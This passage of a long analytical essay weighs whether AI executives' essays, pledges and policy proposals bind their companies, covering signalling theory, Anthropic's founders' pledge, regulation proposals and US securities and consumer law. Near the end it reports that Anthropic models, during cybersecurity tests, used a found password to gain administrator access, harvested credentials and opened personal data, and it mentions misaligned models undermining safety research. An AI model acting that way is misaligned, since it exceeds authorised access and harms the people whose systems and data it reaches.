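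Both worries apply to companies too. Suppose the careful company reaches its most valuable model and finds that keeping the pledge now costs 30 instead of 4. At q = 0.6, the expected penalty for breaking it is only 12. Unless the penalty has risen above 50, the company will probably break the pledge, even if it was sincere when it made it. A new chief executive or new investors could have the same effect. Readers who correctly judge that an author is sincere therefore still don't know whether the company will keep its pledge.

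Patell and Guest propose removing a bad choice instead of raising the penalty for making it, and they call this a foreclosure guarantee. For a company, the nearest equivalent is probably a law of the kind Amodei has requested, which would let a government block a release. Once such a law is in force, it matters much less whether the company still wants to keep its word.

### Is writing a long essay itself a cost?

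Spence's condition gives readers little reason to treat the time a chief executive spends on a 20,000-word essay as a sign of seriousness. The condition requires a signal to be harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals. If the essay takes 200 hours, a careful executive and a careless one both give up those hours, and either could consider the attention of investors and officials worth the time.

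An act that takes effort can still reveal something about a person if it is easier for some kinds of people than for others. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable act that certifies a fact about someone's mind, and their main example is a sincere apology. A detailed apology takes thought, so it shows that the offender values the relationship enough to put in that thought. It also shows that the offender understands what went wrong, since someone who didn't could not have written it.

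AI weakens both kinds of proof by reducing the effort that thinking takes. How much it weakens proof by effort depends on how it changes the gap between authors who have already thought about the subject and those who have not. Suppose impressing readers is worth 10 units of effort to an author. Writing the essay takes 6 units for someone who has thought about AI risk for years and 14 for someone who has not, so only the first person writes it. If AI reduces the effort to 1 unit for each of them, both write it and readers can't tell them apart. If AI halves the effort to 3 and 7 units, a gap remains, but both still write the essay because the reward is 10. The essay could then distinguish them only if the reward were between 3 and 7. Wojtowicz and DeDeo conclude that an act that has become easier in this way can serve as proof only when the reward is smaller.

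The evidence from other settings is mixed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if its author had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to fix spelling and grammar did not have this effect. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an article in Management Science, examined how well employers and investors could pick out good candidates from their writing. Access to ChatGPT reduced accuracy by 4 to 9 per cent, although it improved accuracy in some settings. The loss is modest, but the article addresses 2023-era concerns about a tool far weaker than the systems executives can use now.

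Even before AI, a long essay was weak evidence of a chief executive's own effort, since executives could always hire speechwriters. Length might still show that an author understands the subject, but a live interview is a better test because the interviewer can pursue a weak answer, whereas an essay's author chooses which objections to raise. An executive who understands the risks well may still be careless about them.

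A long essay is useful in one way because it gives critics more sentences to quote back later, which is worse for an author who plans to act differently. But this is the tied-hands mechanism again, and it works only for sentences specific enough for someone to show that the author acted against them.

### Claude's delay and the GPT-4 system card

In their CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner tested their framework on two cases. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until after a competitor released a similar product. The researchers treated both as attempts to go beyond words, and judged Anthropic's more successful. They wrote that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the system card and seemed to have set off a rush among competitors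 to cut corners. Anthropic had given up possible revenue to avoid adding to that rush, and they classed this loss as an installment cost.

Amodei has since given an account that fits this reading. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and did not release it because it feared pushing other companies into a race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that "probably the world gained a few months", and reports that he blamed the decision for Anthropic's loss of the lead in consumer AI.

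The loss looks large in hindsight, but the strength of the signal depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose at the time. Few people in 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become, and ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI too. If Anthropic expected to lose only a little by waiting, a less careful company might have waited as well, perhaps to improve the product. Amodei's stated fear of an arms race suggests that he expected Claude to make a strong impression. He would then have expected to lose more by waiting, which would make the delay stronger evidence of caution. But Amodei gave this account more than three years later, when it suits his company.

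It is also hard to say who the signal was for. Outsiders had never seen the product, so they could not observe Anthropic's decision not to release it and depended largely on the company's own explanation. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concedes that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. An unintended signal can be more trustworthy because nobody staged it, but the public knows the motive for this delay mainly from Anthropic.

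The system card is easier to verify than Anthropic's delay. Researchers could test GPT-4 and compare its behaviour with what OpenAI had written, and the card's frank list of the model's failures gave critics material to use. But a careless company could also have published a card and left out whatever outsiders were unlikely to discover, so the card was at best a moderately costly signal. The size of Anthropic's sacrifice is a reason to rank its delay above the card, but outsiders could check little of that sacrifice, which is a reason not to.

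The delay is also some evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to go first in 2022, which is a narrower conclusion than "Anthropic puts safety before profit". By Amodei's account, the company felt free to join the race once someone else had started it, so the delay is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop while its competitors carried on. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises a related difficulty for the whole industry, which is that signals costly enough to be credible may be incompatible with staying competitive. A company that kept making such sacrifices might not remain one of the leaders whose essays people read.

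### The report and the OpenAI board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this comparison. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, summarises New York Times reporting based on an email by Altman and on unnamed insiders. Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as an academic paper. According to the insiders, Altman also raised the question of whether she should leave the board.

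In November 2023 Toner and three other directors, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Toner, Sutskever and McCauley lost their board seats.

The report's role in this is disputed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker account, from a single source, that Altman tried to force Toner out after the argument by playing directors off against each other. McCauley's later testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit supports part of this account. She said under oath that Altman had misled the board, and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists among the examples a false statement to another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed. KTVU's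 *Live updates* reported that Musk lost, but the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened on the board.

Toner's own explanation gives the CSET report a minor role. After stepping down, she wrote that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023), and in her first long interview she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), called the report a pretext. On this view, removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary board majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. That seems more plausible than the idea that a few pages in a policy paper nearly broke up the company. The report probably mattered because it gave two sides that already distrusted each other something specific to fight over.

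The quarrel is relevant to the pledge example because directors are among the few people who can compare what a chief executive says in public with what the company does, so they help determine q. Altman had an ordinary reason to object, since few companies would want a director to publish praise for a competitor during a regulator's investigation. But if directors expect to lose their seats for criticism this mild, they will be slower to tell outsiders about a broken promise, and the company's next pledge will be weaker evidence.

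## Which sentences in these essays commit a company to anything?

A public promise constrains a company only if someone could later show that the company broke it. To count as a commitment, a sentence must therefore say who will do what, and few sentences in executives' vision essays do that.

### Six kinds of sentence

Five of the examples below come from Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The conditional promise comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Altman cited in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

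| Kind | Example | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Nothing. It can turn out wrong, or the author may not have believed it |
| Statement of values | A credible risk is enough for Anthropic to "pay quite significant costs" | No single act. Critics can only point to a pattern |
| Policy position | The US should not sell advanced chips to China | Lobbying against such a rule, or helping to weaken it |
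| Conditional promise | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and help it instead | The condition comes about and the company carries on as before |
| Firm promise | Anthropic's founders will give away 80 per cent of their wealth | The deadline passes without the act, or the founders withdraw |
| Disclosure of a fact | In some models, filters against bioweapons use close to 5 per cent of the cost of running the model | Nothing. It can only be false |

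The word "we" makes it hard to tell whether a sentence commits the company or calls on others to act. When Amodei wrote that "we need to draw a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", he meant citizens and governments, so the sentence puts no particular duty on Anthropic.

Readers can also mistake a disclosure for a promise. Altman wrote in his 2023 essay that OpenAI capped the returns its shareholders could earn. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, but that didn't make his statement false, because he had described the arrangement without promising to keep it. Disclosures are still useful because outsiders can sometimes check them immediately.

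How much a conditional promise binds a company depends largely on who decides whether the condition is met. If OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help, the company can keep competing indefinitely without breaking its promise.

### A six-point test

To see how firmly a sentence binds its author, a reader can look for six things:

- **Actor:** which company or person will act?
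- **Act:** what exactly will they do? "Publish the test results" is an act, and "take safety seriously" is not.
- **Date:** by when? Without a date, the company is never late.
- **Visible result:** could an outsider tell whether it happened?
- **Exceptions:** when would the promise not apply? A promise without exceptions sounds stronger, but it leaves the company free to invent one later.
- **Cost of reversal:** what would the company lose by going back on it?

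A statement is a commitment only if it specifies who will do what. The other points determine how easily anyone can hold the company to the commitment.

A hypothetical pledge that meets every criterion might read: "From 1 March 2027, we will publish an outside tester's report on each new model at least 14 days before releasing it, unless a government orders us to keep the findings secret, and we will pay $100 million to a named charity each time we fail."

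The next table applies the test to the sentence or proposal closest to a promise in each of five texts: Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI* and Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. The last column counts unconditional statements that the company or its leaders will do a particular thing, so it excludes aims, hopes and plans. The count for Hassabis covers only his plan for a standards body, and the count for Amodei leaves out the footnotes.

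| Author | Closest thing to a promise | Actor | Act | Date | Visible result | Exceptions | Cost of reversal | Firm promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Say more about independent audits within the year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little | 1 |
| Amodei | Founders give away 80 per cent of their wealth | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Reputation | 3 |
| Zuckerberg | "focus Meta's efforts towards building this future" | Yes | No | No | No | No | Little | 0 |
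| Hassabis | Laboratories share models with a new body before release | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Little | 0 |
| Suleyman | Build technology "explicitly designed only to serve humanity" | Yes | No | No | No | No | Little | 0 |

In his line about operating as if the risks were existential, Altman specifies who will act but not what they will do, so the line belongs with the statements of values. The only promise with a date in his essay was to talk about audits, which a blog post would have fulfilled. Zuckerberg's letter on Meta's website mentions the company's "capability and will" to reach billions of people, but almost any spending on AI would be consistent with that. Hassabis clearly forecasts that AGI is "probably only a few short years away", but his proposal concerns what laboratories in general should do.

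Amodei's three promises are spread over about 20,000 words. Besides the founders' pledge, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to matching its employees' donations of shares, and that it would "in the near future" share its ideas for looking after its own employees as AI changes their work. None of these promises covers what Anthropic will do with a dangerous model. The closest he came was a "feasible goal for 2026" to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. He also suggested that companies might publicly commit to not doing certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware or using their AI products for propaganda, but he didn't make that commitment on Anthropic's behalf.

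These essays contain very few commitments that a reader could hold the five men to. This is not evidence of bad faith. Companies have better places for detailed promises, such as contracts and safety policies, and an executive who feels bound by promises has more reason to avoid making them than one who doesn't.

### The founders' 80 per cent

"All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth," Amodei wrote in January 2026, in a passage on what the rich should do about inequality caused by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Forbes then estimated each of the seven founders' wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion.

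Anthropic repeated the pledge in October in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the new wording, under which the founders pledge "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic". This probably changes the total very little, since most of their wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares. But the S-1 lists all seven founders as people who may sell shares in the offering (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), and the new wording leaves it unclear whether 80 per cent of the money from those sales would still go to charity.

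The bigger difference is in how firm the pledges are. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that Anthropic described them in the S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. The founders may not have retreated. Perhaps the pledge was always revocable, and nobody had to say so until lawyers drafted a document in which a misstatement can be expensive. Still, someone who read only the January essay would have thought the promise firmer than it was.

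Anthropic's promise to match employees' donations, made in the same passage, became more definite over those months and now has written terms, filed with the S-1. According to Canelakes, the company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer staff pledge. These terms let an employee calculate what Anthropic owes, whereas the founders' promise doesn't specify how much they should have given by any particular date.

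Meanwhile the founders' pledge had become much more expensive to keep. At the offering price of $83 a share, it was worth $112 billion, more than five times the January figure. Each founder's stake was then worth about $20 billion, so giving away 80 per cent would leave each with about $4 billion, slightly more than their whole estimated fortune in January.

#### What it shows about motive

If the founders mean to keep the pledge, they have less to gain personally from taking risks. Suppose releasing a model too early would raise Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, adding $200 million to a founder's stake. A founder who keeps the pledge would end up with $40 million of that and give away $160 million.

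This makes it harder to argue that the founders are motivated only by money. It is much weaker evidence that they would give up profit or speed for safety. The $40 million they would keep is still a lot, and a founder who cares about the causes has a reason to want the other $160 million too. A generous person can be careless about AI risk, and may be more tempted to press ahead if a higher share price means more money for vaccines.

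#### What could enforce it

The pledge has no deadline, so a founder who had given nothing by 2040 could still say that the donation was coming. The founders have also agreed not to sell shares for a period after the offering. According to Canelakes, this period lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with some shares eligible for release after about 180 days. A lack of large gifts before the middle of 2027 will therefore mean little.

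Anthropic's own employees are the most likely enforcers. About half of them take part in the company's donation programme, and they would have good reason to resent a founder who backed out. That resentment would be an audience cost, and it may be substantial for founders who have to keep recruiting and retaining scarce researchers.

The founders could reduce their dependence on reputation by giving shares away irrevocably, and Amodei has started to. Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership but advise on where the money goes. The donated shares were worth about $380 million at the offering price, and Amodei can't take them back, so they are a sunk cost. They are about 2 per cent of what he pledged. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money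 may take years to reach a working charity, and outsiders may then find it hard to trace.

#### What the founders keep

In the January essay, Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to "give away both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth.

The seven founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company they own together. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. Founders have a say in how its votes are cast as long as they keep 2 per cent of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. The share lapses if the number of founders remaining in the company stays below three for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on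 a matter, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, acts as a counterweight by electing a majority of Anthropic's board. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Founder control could serve safety, because ordinary shareholders might vote down an expensive delay. Founders with 50.1 per cent of the vote and a fifth of their former stake could accept the delay and would have less to lose from it. But the arrangement also makes Anthropic's conduct depend more heavily on the character of seven people. Their pledge is some evidence of their generosity, but little evidence of what they would do if caution became very expensive.

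### Asking for a law

Policy positions fall between talk and commitment, because a company that asks for a law promises nothing but must comply if the law passes. The company's expected loss from asking depends on how much the law would hurt it and how much the request increases the law's chance of passing.

Suppose that a testing law would cost a careful company $2 billion and a careless one $10 billion, and that a reputation for supporting it is worth $300 million to either. An essay raises the law's chances by a tenth of a percentage point. Adding a $40 million lobbying campaign raises them by five points. The expected costs are:

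| | Essay only | Essay and lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | $2 million | $140 million |
| Careless company | $10 million | $540 million |

Both companies would publish the essay, since it costs them far less than the $300 million they gain, so readers learn almost nothing from its request alone about which company is careful. They can learn a good deal from the lobbying, because only the careful company would pay for it.

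This result might not hold if the law hurts the company's rivals more than the company itself. It also might not hold if the company publicly lobbies for a strong law while privately working to weaken it, which is the clearest way to break a policy position and one of the harder ones to detect.

#### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that every model above a certain level of computing power should be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared the scheme, which would include the power to block releases, to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

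Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the company's ideas as "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington". The request by itself therefore carried little risk for Anthropic, because nobody expected it to become law soon. The "substantial financial backing" that came with it had no stated sum or date, so it also does poorly on the six-point test.

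Anthropic has spent money on policy, however. According to Canelakes, it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It announced the first $20 million in February, months before the essay, so that half can't count as keeping the June promise, though it is evidence that Anthropic already wanted regulation. The full $40 million was about a quarter of one per cent of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year, so a less committed company could also have afforded it.

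Anthropic's earlier requests are informative for a different reason: some of them succeeded. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company supported. But these laws mainly require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already disclosing a great deal. Mandatory testing with a power to block releases would restrict Anthropic much more.

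How much of a sacrifice Amodei's proposal is depends on what would happen without the law. Axios reported that by mid-July Washington had already intervened twice without one, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The proposal limits the blocking power to the four named dangers and asks for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. A company facing improvised restrictions might prefer such a law to none, so the proposal is less of a sacrifice than it first appears, though it could still be good policy.

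#### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis made a more modest proposal that had a better chance of being adopted. He wanted a body like FINRA, a private watchdog that the American securities industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. He told Axios he hoped the body would be running "before year-end".

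Besides Altman and Nadella, the idea's early supporters included Suleyman and the heads of the payments company Block and the software company Box, according to Fortune (2026). Executives give up almost nothing by endorsing a voluntary scheme, so the list is better evidence that the scheme might happen than that its supporters are careful. Companies would give up more if the reviews became a condition for selling a model, which Hassabis allowed for, because a compulsory month's wait would matter in a race this close.

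Altman's proposal in the Financial Times was more ambitious and further from being implemented. Axios describes it as an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Strict enforcement could be a heavy burden on OpenAI, but an agreement among many governments would probably take years, so calling for one has little effect on the company now.

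A proposal that AI executives took to a G7 summit was also weak on enforcement. They asked governments to share oversight with the companies through common standards. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that leaders should accept, provided that governments and civil society helped set the standards and there was some way to enforce them.

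Any of these executives could turn a policy position into a firm promise by pledging that his company will do on its own what he wants the law to require. Google DeepMind could promise to give outside testers every new model 30 days before release, whether or not anyone sets up a standards body. Anthropic could promise not to release a model that independent assessors had judged too dangerous. Fear of losing ground to rivals is a respectable reason to hesitate, but it is a weaker reason to refuse inspectors than to refuse to slow down, because inspections would put a company at much less of a disadvantage. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic made roughly this distinction. It would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but it would take part in pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, only if the rest of the industry did too.

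## When can a public statement be held against a company in law?

US courts rarely enforce the kinds of statements that fill a vision essay. A company runs the greatest legal risk when its leader makes a specific false claim about the present. The risk is much lower when a forecast fails or the company doesn't live up to a stated value. Several bodies of law apply, and they differ in what a claimant must prove and who can sue.

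In a statement that Anthropic published in October 2025 to answer critics of its policy positions, Amodei wrote that the company's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He added that Anthropic had done this while deploying AI "thoughtfully and responsibly", and that "There are products we will not build and risks we will not take". The revenue figure could get a company into legal trouble, but the other two claims almost certainly could not.

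### Securities fraud

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues under it must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would have cared about. The investor must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on it and lost money because of it. Only people who bought or sold the securities can sue, though the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can bring its own cases.

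The statement doesn't have to appear in an official document. Elon Musk lost a trial in California over public remarks he made in 2022, when he was buying Twitter. Law360 reported in *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* that he had asked an appeals court to review two orders in the case.

#### Vague praise

A false revenue figure could support a legal claim, but "thoughtfully and responsibly" is puffery, the legal term for praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In a leading California case, Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was breaking it. Hurd resigned in 2010 after an investigation found inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell. In 2017 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against shareholders who had sued, because a code of ethics sets out aspirations and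 doesn't promise that everyone will meet them.

Although Amodei's line about products that Anthropic will not build sounds firmer, he didn't name any, so an investor could hardly show that the company had built one.

Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System (2021) gave companies another defence. Goldman had told investors that "Our clients' interests always come first." In 2010 the SEC accused the bank of misleading clients about a mortgage investment by not telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's share price fell, and shareholders argued that the earlier reassurance had kept the price too high. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected the price, because a vague reassurance may not match a specific scandal. In 2023 an appeals court refused to let the shareholders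 sue as a group, which often ends such a case because few investors can afford to sue alone.

Suppose Meta's shares fell on news that it had skipped a particular safety test. Investors would struggle to base a lawsuit on Zuckerberg's promise to "focus Meta's efforts towards building this future". They would have a much better case if he had written that Meta runs that test on every model before release.

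#### Forecasts

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, meaning statements about plans or future results. A listed company is not liable to private investors for such a statement if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without those warnings, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. So if Huang sincerely forecast superintelligence by 2028 and it didn't arrive, Nvidia's shareholders would almost certainly have no claim.

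The safe harbour doesn't cover claims about the present, even when they appear in the same sentence as a forecast. In a 2017 case about Quality Systems, which made software for doctors' practices, the Ninth Circuit held that executives could not protect false claims about current sales prospects by combining them with projections. An executive who wrote "our models already do most of our research, so AGI is two years away" would be protected only for the forecast about AGI.

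The safe harbour has two exclusions that matter for AI companies. It doesn't cover companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC, such as OpenAI when Altman wrote his 2023, 2024 and 2025 essays, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution", courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering if specific warnings came with it. But a buyer who finds a material false statement of fact in the registration statement doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

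#### Opinions

Many of the most striking claims in the essays are opinions. The leading case on liability for opinions is Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, if the opinion included a false statement of fact, or if the company misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion.

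Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If he believes that figure, nobody could win a case by showing that a better estimate was 50 per cent. A company that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would be at greater legal risk if its own safety team had concluded the opposite. One dissenter might not be enough to support a case. The Supreme Court gave the example of a company that doesn't mention one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues have approved a practice.

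The State of AI, a news site, identified a version of this problem in Anthropic's share offering. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's alignment leads, had publicly warned of dangers far worse than financial loss. If Anthropic played down those dangers in its filing, it would be contradicted by a senior employee's public statements. Under Omnicare, that contradiction would be useful evidence for investors, but they would still have to show that it made the company's stated opinion misleading.

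#### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC has brought several cases over what lawyers call AI-washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had advertised that it used AI to turn clients' data into investment decisions, but it had no such system. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, but the authorities alleged that contract workers completed them by hand.

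These cases all concern claims about what a product could do at the time. The same reasoning would apply to an essay's false claim that AI already writes most of a company's code, but not to a sincere prediction that AI will cure most diseases.

### Publicity before a share offering

Even true statements can create liability for a company preparing its first share offering. The company may not offer shares to the general public before it publicly files its registration statement. After that, it may make written offers only through a prospectus. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, to include publicity that stirs up interest in the shares. People who buy shares after an illegal offer have a year to sue for their money back.

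These rules became a problem for Google in 2004, when Playboy published an interview with the company's founders shortly before its public offering. Google responded by reprinting the interview in its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

A company planning a public offering can safely say little about it, as Anthropic's notices show. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It cited Rule 135, which allows a bare notice of a planned offering. In its notice of 26 October, Anthropic (2026) said it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus". Between the two notices, its chief financial officer was reportedly answering questions from would-be investors in San Francisco (Gizmodo, *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About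 AI Backlash*). The SEC permits such private meetings with large professional investors.

Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development appeared on 12 September, 44 days before the public filing. An essay about policy that doesn't mention the shares is probably not an offer. The SEC also protects many statements a company makes more than 30 days before filing, if they don't refer to the offering. But the company must take reasonable steps to stop the text from circulating during those 30 days, which is hard with an essay on the public web.

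### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

The risk factors in a prospectus describe what could hurt the investment. Anthropic's are unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put their length at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as those in Meta's prospectus.

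The table compares the prospectus, as Nolan, Ortutay and Mills report it, with what Amodei has written or said elsewhere.

| Subject | Amodei | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The chance that AI destroys humanity is 10 to 25 per cent | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention |
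| Safety and speed | A credible risk is enough for Anthropic to "pay quite significant costs" | Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures |
| Concentrated power | Those at the front of the AI boom should give away wealth and power | AI could concentrate wealth and power and "destabilize the geopolitical order" |

Both columns list much the same dangers, but Amodei gives numbers and dates for some of them. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly a complaint about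 the type of document, since risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money.

Warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of candour because investors who lose money find it harder to sue over a danger that the company described in advance. A careless company therefore has as much reason as a careful one to list every danger its lawyers can think of. Companies still choose what to emphasise. As Gizmodo noted, SpaceX warned in its prospectus that offensive images made by its Grok chatbot might damage its reputation, but did not appear to mention broader public opposition to AI.

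The specific facts in Anthropic's filing are more informative, because misstating them in a registration statement would be risky for the company. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

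Leaving such incidents out would also have been risky. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over a similar omission. Alphabet had warned that security failures could happen but had not revealed that Google had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data. Anthropic may have disclosed the incidents because it is unusually open, or because its lawyers wanted to avoid a similar lawsuit. Either way, readers learned something they could not have learned from a general warning.

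Nolan quotes another passage that is more revealing than the talk of extinction. Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The company also wrote that its ability to measure the problem "may decline". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is nonetheless to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. This is compatible with Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic is also stating clearly, in a document with legal consequences, that it expects to keep racing if the industry doesn't slow down.

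Rijo reported that Anthropic added more text on AI safety when it amended the filing (*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and concerns something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but many state laws let them bring similar claims.

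The clearest cases involve numerical claims. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency alleged that the detector was only 53 per cent accurate on general text.

A vision essay is harder to classify, because US law protects political argument much more strongly than advertising. The best guide is the California case Kasky v. Nike. Nike had answered critics of its overseas factories with letters and press releases, and the activist Marc Kasky sued it for false advertising. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

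On that reasoning, Amodei's statement that bioweapon filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models could count as commercial speech, because it describes Anthropic's product, but his argument for chip export controls would not. A court would therefore probably assess an essay sentence by sentence. Altman's promise to operate as if the risks were existential would be hard to challenge even as advertising, because no consumer could say exactly what it meant.

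In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena lets the agency compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew, which raises the chance of catching a false statement, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

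Anthropic lists the inquiry in its prospectus (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company also warned that it might face enforcement that similar rivals did not. The subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence that the FTC isn't singling out Anthropic, though it doesn't rule out political motives.

### State laws on frontier AI

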